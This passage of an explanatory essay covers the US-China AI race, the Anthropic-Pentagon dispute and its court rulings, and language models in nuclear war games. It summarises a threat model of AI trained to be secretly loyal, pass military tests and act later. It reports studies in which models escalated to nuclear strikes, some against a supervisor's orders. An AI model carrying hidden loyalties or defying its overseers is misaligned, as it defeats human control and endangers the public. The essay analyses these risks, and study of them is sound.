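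On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of CNAS describe such campaigns as a way around the chip controls. They say unauthorised access to American models lets Chinese developers progress at a speed and scale that would otherwise be impossible.

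Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already responded in July talks with the United States by defending distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is standard, but that defence doesn't address unauthorised access. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

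The second view fits the test results better. Zhou reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of web programming, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which would be unlikely if Moonshot had only copied them. Moonshot could still have used distillation as a starting point for its own work. The reports don't say how many answers the companies collected or how much worse their models would be without them.

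Distillation can pass on only what appears in the stronger model's outputs. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, American companies could therefore lengthen their lead by blocking suspicious accounts or keeping their best models private. These measures would gain little if Chinese developers could have made most of that progress without it.

### What a lead of a few months would buy

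Aschenbrenner wants a leading country to spend part of its lead on safety. If the United States stopped and China kept its present pace, a three-month lead would last three months. It would last longer if Chinese developers slowed for lack of new American models to learn from, and less time if Beijing responded by speeding up, or if projects such as Z.ai's succeeded in automating research. Dividing the lead by the rival's speed, where 1 is its present pace, gives the length of pause after which the two would be level:

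| Lead | Rival slows to half its pace | Rival keeps its pace | Rival doubles its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Slowing down would give American developers the same amount of extra time as stopping. If they worked at half speed and China kept its pace, a three-month lead would last six months. They would do three months' work in that time, so they would gain three extra months.

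A three-month lead would be long enough to test one new model thoroughly, since the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers used to have months for this. But it would cover only half of the pause Aschenbrenner expects developers to need, and far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Of the three estimates of the lead, only Trump's, at least a year, would allow for Aschenbrenner's pause and leave the United States clearly ahead. If Trump is right about the lead, he has less reason to refuse to slow down.

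If the United States used up its whole lead by pausing, American developers might still overtake China again because they have far more computing power, unless China had gained a decisive advantage in the meantime. But a lead over China is useful for safety only if the leading American companies slow down together, since any company that paused alone would probably fall behind the others long before a Chinese company caught up.

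## Do governments control AI companies, or the reverse?

A lead over China can make AI development safer only if someone holds the leading American companies to a common slowdown. In September 2026 their executives asked the government to help do this. Earlier that year the US government had cut one developer off from federal customers in an afternoon, and later forced two of its models off the market within hours. It had less success in making the company accept its terms, and it employs few people who could supervise an AI developer.

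### What each side can do to the other

Governments can stop buying a company's AI, restrict its exports, require licences, take shares in the company, go to court and use emergency powers. Most of these powers are older than the AI industry. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies put national-defence orders ahead of their other work. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the Commerce Department can limit who uses a model even though Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. The main gap is that no federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model, though some bills in Congress would.

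The companies' main strength is that few others can do what they do. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and that defence and intelligence agencies were using them to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyber operations.

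Companies also spend money on politics. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman's political fund raised far more, over $100 million. Companies can also gain influence by hiring former officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, was until recently deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. People like her know how officials think, which can help a company influence the government, but they may also make the company more sympathetic to the government's concerns. Outsiders can rarely tell which effect is larger.

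A company can threaten to leave a country, as Google did in Australia. An American developer's threat to leave the United States would be weak, because most of its data centres and customers are there and the Commerce Department could treat moving a model abroad as an export.

### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested most of these powers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed the department to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or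 lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

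Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. Amodei wrote that weapons which choose and attack targets without a human might one day be critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the department on improving their reliability, and says it did not accept. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An AI system could combine millions of these records into a picture of anyone's life, so the government could lawfully carry out the kind of surveillance that warrants are meant to prevent.

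The department objected to a supplier deciding how the armed forces use what they buy. Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. After the later court ruling, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the Pentagon's case by pointing to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders can't plan a mission around a tool if its maker might object partway through.

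Under either kind of contract, a party with a stake in the outcome helps decide how the military may use AI. If the contract allows all lawful uses, the department interprets the laws that restrain it, often in secret. If it excludes some of those uses, an unelected company makes part of the decision, and the company may be wrong about the military's needs.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused two days later, and pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

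### The order of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. But he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

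The Office of Personnel Management obeyed the order the same day by blocking Claude, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security stopped using it within about a week. None of them appears to have examined whether Claude was unsafe.

The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which in February was running at $14 billion a year. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, suggests that the government's actions might not hurt the company much financially, since its revenue had more than tripled by May. The order to contractors was far more threatening. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic much of its computing power and also sell to the military, so Hegseth's post, read literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Neither stopped renting to Anthropic,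 and a court soon blocked the order, but some defence contractors stopped using Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave the judges evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

The government's later conduct did not suggest that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April Anthropic offered selected organisations the first version of Mythos. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it, and on 17 April Amodei had constructive talks at the White House. One explanation is that the government wanted Anthropic's models all along and used the designation to get them without conditions.

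### Export controls on two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure, and a related model, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to block both models from every foreign national. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a letter obtained by Reuters in which Lutnick attributed the order to fears that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

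The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic turned the models back on after 18 days.

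Anthropic said in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order met few of these conditions. It showed that the government can stop a frontier release without a new law, which supporters of a slowdown might welcome. But it also took the tools away from people defending networks, and a company that cannot predict such an order has little guidance on what would count as safe enough.

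### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation and the order to agencies on 26 March, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

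| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| The law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether bad intent matters | Yes, and the judge found none | No |
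| How the judges saw Claude's limits | Contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce | Restrictions trained into the model, which could stop it working |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| The missing notice and hearing | A breach of due process | Harmless, since the government could act urgently and would have decided the same way |
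| Result | The designation and the order to contractors are void | The Pentagon may remove Anthropic's products from its systems and its contractors' work for it |

The appeals court based its decision on what Claude might do after delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges cited evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and accepted that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The refusals in the California court record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

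The government had a weaker case on access. Michael's memo justifying the designation had warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or alter or switch off a model once the department has it, and that the department tests each version before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. So the danger the appeals court accepted was that Claude might refuse a task because of its training. Testing might reveal such refusals in advance but could not rule them out.

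The two courts disagree less about the law than their opposite results suggest. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals judges as having "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions, because the law in that case required a bad motive. The courts do seem to disagree about why the government acted. The appeals judges reasoned that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on safety, so the speech could not have been the cause. Judge Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and to how broad the punishment was.

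The evidence partly supports both accounts. The deadline was about a contract clause, which suggests that the contract caused the break. But if the department had only wanted another supplier, it could have dropped the contract without ordering every company that sells to the military to shun Anthropic. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower exclusion than the one Judge Lin struck down.

Judge Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, since it follows words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any supplier that honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives examples of what the majority's reading might cover, such as a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full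 court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The government as a shareholder

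The US government can also own part of a company. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts stakes in 40 companies, acquired in a little over a year. In the largest early deal, in August 2025, the government got 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants that the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid.

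Klaassen describes such stakes as bids for control. Observer, which puts the total at $30.8 billion in 49 deals since January 2025, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In the Intel deal, the government took no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with the board. Observer argues that a private investor would not normally accept such terms, and they support its view, at least on paper. A government that also grants export licences and subsidies may get its way without a board seat, but it would be using those powers and not its shares.

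In June 2026 US officials discussed taking government stakes in AI developers. OpenAI would give the government shares, and a fund would distribute some of the profits to American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies". Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the government own half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said the two of them were not that far apart on economics.

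Ownership could give the government the information it lacks about what developers are building, if the terms included board seats and inspections. It would also give the government a reason to keep the companies growing. Half of Anthropic at its stock-market debut would have been worth about $750 billion. If a pause then cut the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose $150 billion, and if the fund paid dividends to every household, voters would bear some of the loss. This would make it harder for the government to order a slowdown.

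### Taking over a company

Aschenbrenner expected the government to go further and take over the leading developers as AGI came near. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* how it might do this cheaply. The Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays fair compensation. If a company had 100 million ordinary shares at $2 each, the government could seize 51% of them for $102 million and then appoint the managers.

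In theory, Anthropic's structure makes it even cheaper for the government to take control. A trust holds a special share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds another with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's profits. Porcaro argues that the government might seize only these two shares and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic was then hoping to list.

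If the US government seized an AI developer, shareholders would sue, and courts might not accept the price or the method. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War, so a president would probably need Congress's approval. Engineers could also resign, and a developer without its researchers would have its existing models but little ability to build the next ones. Porcaro thinks a seizure is unlikely soon. The threat of one could still affect a company's decisions, much as the threat to use the Defense Production Act was part of the bargaining in February.

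### How China steers its companies

The Chinese party-state has similar tools and fewer limits on their use. Its military-civil fusion strategy directs commercial technology towards the armed forces, and Observer notes that Xi chairs the commission in charge of it. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Large private firms have Communist Party committees. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, a form of licensing that the United States lacks. The rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so they serve censorship as well as safety.

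Small shareholdings give the state more influence than their size implies. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed company had bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government owns almost 10% of Intel but appoints none of its directors.

Beijing has also made examples of companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, less than two weeks after Ma criticised them in a speech. The sale would have been the largest in history. The following year they fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan. No court overruled the regulators, whereas Judge Lin overruled Hegseth.

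China's leaders still depend on private companies for technical progress. After investment in the sector slumped, Xi invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a meeting in February 2025 and encouraged them. The state can more easily forbid its companies to do something, such as buy Nvidia's H200 chips, than make them invent something, so a slowdown would be easier to order than a technical advance. If China and the United States agreed to slow down together, Beijing would have more ways than Washington to make its companies comply. Outsiders would have fewer ways to find out whether it had done so, because a Chinese company can't fight the government in public as Anthropic did.

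### When a government punishes a company for its limits

The obvious danger in the Anthropic case is that other developers will learn not to set limits on how their AI is used. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but a company with $1 billion in annual revenue would have lost up to a tenth of it. The Pentagon had no trouble finding replacements. By May 2026, Google, xAI and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for its classified systems.

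The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic gained customers from the dispute. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, while some users deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. In July OpenAI published principles under which its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These limits are close to the two for which the government had punished Anthropic.

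The Pentagon may have tolerated these limits from OpenAI for one of two reasons. OpenAI's terms may restrict the Pentagon less in practice. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's first deal as "safety theater", though he was a competitor with a grievance. Or the Pentagon may have objected to a supplier arguing with it in public, as Judge Lin concluded. In the first case, the punishment weakened the limits, while in the second it left them in place but made companies quieter about them, which would still deprive the public of information.

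Developers make models safer partly by training them to refuse harmful requests, and the appeals court's majority treated this training as a way of manipulating the product. If that reading stands, a developer selling to the Pentagon has a legal reason to train fewer refusals into its models. The ruling does not outlaw safety training, because the department would still have to find a significant risk and conclude that milder measures were unavailable. But it lets officials choose which refusals to tolerate. They have good reasons to want some removed, since a model that unexpectedly refuses to do its job during a battle is also unsafe.

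### When a government needs its supplier

A government can also become so dependent on a company that it does not dare to restrain it. In November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal worth about $300 million for Maven, Palantir's battlefield software. Its defence minister says Poland will keep the servers and the data, but Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about the company, says Palantir will still write and update the software. France decided in June to replace Palantir with a French supplier at its domestic intelligence service, so a country can leave such a relationship if it has an alternative.

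The US government has several alternatives to Anthropic, so it could give the Pentagon 180 days to remove the company's products without needing Anthropic to relent. But it does depend on the small group of frontier developers as a whole. If they all agreed on the same limits, the government would have no alternative except the emergency powers it threatened to use in February. Some people would see such a joint refusal as a useful check on a reckless government, and others as unelected executives overruling an elected government, which was Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic.

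A lack of knowledge may hinder regulation more than a lack of alternatives does. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers volunteer their models for government testing. The Commerce Department has about two dozen export-control officers abroad, and its enforcement arm has a budget of $122 million, less than Nvidia earns in three hours by Observer's calculation. CNAS estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. In November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, four agencies had wanted it blacklisted for months.

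This may explain why the government looks strong in the Anthropic dispute and weak elsewhere. Lutnick needed only a letter to stop one well-known American company from releasing a model. Tracking thousands of chips through foreign resellers, or judging the quality of a developer's safety tests, takes staff and expertise over many years. A slowdown among several companies would also require that kind of sustained staffing and expertise.

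### When the state runs the project

A state project would have a safety advantage, because a government that owned all the leading American developers could slow them down together without any of them losing customers to another. It could also protect the models better from theft. But it is doubtful that the government would slow down while racing China, given Trump's refusal in September 2026.

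A secret federal project would also remove most of the checks that now exist. Much of what the public knows about the risks inside AI companies comes from published safety policies, resignations such as Jacob Coxon's, and journalists. On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices. A state could not easily sue a secret federal project, and the project's staff would break the law by describing classified work. Courts might not restrain it either. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Anthropic designation after weighing the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of military AI during a war.

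The worst case is that somebody uses the technology to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would let a very small group do this, even in an established democracy. As Aschenbrenner noted, past dictators needed the cooperation of soldiers and police. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways around that:

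- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- The head of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to their maker, pass the military's security tests and act later.
- A few senior people in a company or government could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to power.

The argument applies to both sides of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A military with fully autonomous weapons and no limits on their use makes the first route possible. The second route is a version of the fear Michael expressed in his memo, that a supplier could hide something in a model. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done so or could control a deployed model, but a company that trained a secret loyalty into a model would not need access to it after deployment.

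Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against such uses, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier's AI has a 20% chance of containing a hidden loyalty. If one company supplies the whole army, there is a 20% chance that a plotter controls all of it. If three suppliers each equip a third, and their chances are independent, a plotter with access to all three hidden loyalties would have only a 0.8% chance of controlling the whole army. However, the chance that at least a third of the army is compromised would rise from 20% to 49%, which is why the audits matter too.

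Nobody has yet carried out the kind of coup this research describes. It would require AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and governments that allow this. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons in February 2026 partly because he considered current models too unreliable for the job. As models improve, that obstacle will disappear, leaving only the limits that governments and companies have agreed to keep.

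## Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of decisions to use the weapons. Even if all seven keep their word, AI could make nuclear war more likely in four ways:

- It could give leaders false warnings or bad advice in a crisis.
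- It could help one state find another's submarines and mobile missiles, or shoot down the missiles that survived an attack.
- It could make cyberattacks on nuclear command systems easier.
- A government could strike because it feared what a rival's AGI would soon be able to do.

False information from AI has already brought the US military close to a confrontation with a nuclear power. The case for the other three risks depends mostly on argument and calculation.

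### False alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Relations were already very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected no missiles. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

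Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the incident came to war. But his scepticism was sound, because attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very good warning system will be false. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real, even if the system never missed an attack.

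The next table varies the false-alarm rate. The last column assumes a severe crisis, in which the chance of an attack that day has risen to one in 10,000.

| Daily chance of a false alarm | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real, normal day | Share of alarms that are real, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 years | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 years | 1% | 50% |
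| 1 in 100,000 | 270 years | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 50% | 99% |

The best argument for using AI in early warning is that it could reduce false alarms. A system trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have recognised it in 1983. AI could also compare satellite, radar and other data faster than people can, giving leaders more time to decide.

Independent sensors make it much easier to tell real attacks from false alarms. Suppose the first system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a second sensor always detects a real attack but wrongly confirms only one in 1,000 false alarms. On a normal day, an alarm from both would be real 91% of the time, compared with 1% for an alarm from the first system alone. But if the same AI model interpreted the data from both sensors, one flaw could cause errors in both readings, and the second report would add little.

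Nobody could confirm from experience that an AI warning system was as good as its designers hoped. To be 95% sure that it gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 100,000, its operators would have to run it for about 820 years without one. To test whether it would detect an attack, they would have to rely on simulations, since nobody has recorded a real attack. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that AI might improve military forecasts in general, but that without real test data it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or badly misleading. A long period without errors could also make an officer in Petrov's position less willing to overrule the system.

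Automation can also reduce the pressure to respond to a doubtful warning. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service a semi-automatic launch system called Perimeter, which leaders could switch on in a crisis. If it then lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a small crew in a bunker gained the authority to retaliate by launching rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles. A leader who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether a warning was real, knowing that the country could retaliate even if he died.

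The drawback is that a fault in the system could matter most in a crisis, when only a few frightened people would be able to stop it. Governments may also want automation to make their nuclear threats more credible. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may have this effect because people have less control over them.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

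A mistake in ordinary intelligence work can start a crisis long before any missile warning. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such a case. During the war with Iran that spring, the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

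Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

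The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account relies on four anonymous sources. One of them said that the report "almost started a war", but that is hard to judge. China might have answered a boarding with a protest, and a clash at sea would still have been several steps from nuclear war. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. He is more convincing when he complains that it received much less attention than the danger of rogue AI, because people were supervising the system and still nearly acted on its mistake.

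The incident shows the limits of human control. People asked the question, sent the report and planned the operation, but the report's familiar format made the chatbot's guess look like checked intelligence, and most readers had no way of knowing that it came from a chatbot. Officials had time for a second look, which they might not have if they believed missiles were on the way.

More use of AI means more such errors for people to catch. In January Hegseth announced a strategy to make AI available to about three million Pentagon personnel. Intelligence experts told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what these tools produce. If analysts wrote 1,000 reports a day with AI and one in 10,000 contained a false and alarming claim, such a report would appear about every ten days. If reviewers caught 99% of them, one would still get through about every three years.

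### Language models in war games

Researchers have tested what AI models do when they play national leaders or advise them. Payne, a specialist in strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do, at the same time as its opponent. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

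In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. Tactical weapons are those meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. The mildest move they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 7% of their moves. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

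The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons, because Payne counts any move at or above the tactical threshold, including threats of all-out attack as well as actual strikes. Two of the three all-out wars came from a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move in both cases, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

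The rules also reward escalation. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but the scoring has no separate penalty for millions of deaths. A model that only tries to win therefore has good reason to escalate. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

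Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, used a simpler format. They wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to choose from a short list of actions for a particular country. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which gave them about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

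Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% it chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser whose answer to the same question changes from one attempt to the next is unreliable. The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. That difference isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear strategies.

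Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language of the question can affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Nine models advised a country that could destroy an opponent with no risk of retaliation. Touchent left all moral considerations out of the instructions and presented the decision as a move in a game. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Five other models recommended a launch nearly all the time in every language.

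All three studies included GPT-5.2, so its results show how much depends on the design:

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question about a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Long game with no deadline | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Crossed the tactical threshold in every game |
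| Touchent | One move in a game with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

None of these numbers alone measures a model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. The variation between them is concerning because a real crisis will differ from every test and may well involve a deadline.

### Could AI advisers make fewer mistakes than people?

The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues have no human players for comparison, so they can't show whether the models were worse than people. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study used much older models.

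Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argue that people can control this tendency with a few simple steps. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had set five language models to play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days, and all five models escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that a later experiment with 12 newer models produced similar results, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model that had little safety training and changed its settings and instructions:

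| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 28% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |
| Much less randomness in the model's answers | 48% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare, at roughly six in ten simulations. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

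They tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, so a country that always gave in would have scored very well. Their result is also worrying, because if 50 words can make a model much more cautious, other words can make it more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues found this when they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a nuclear strike. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options significantly more often, by up to 8 percentage points. A frightened official might well write something similar in a real crisis.

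The stronger argument for AI advice is that leaders make mistakes too. They have misread rivals, trusted bad intelligence and acted in anger, and an AI system could point out an explanation that a tired staff had missed. Kreps hopes that rivals' AI forecasts might even reduce misunderstandings between them. The safest use of AI would be to raise doubts about an alarm and let people decide whether the alarm is real. A system used only in this way could still lead officials to dismiss a real warning, but on a normal day, when nearly every alarm is false, that is much less likely than a false alarm.

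### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

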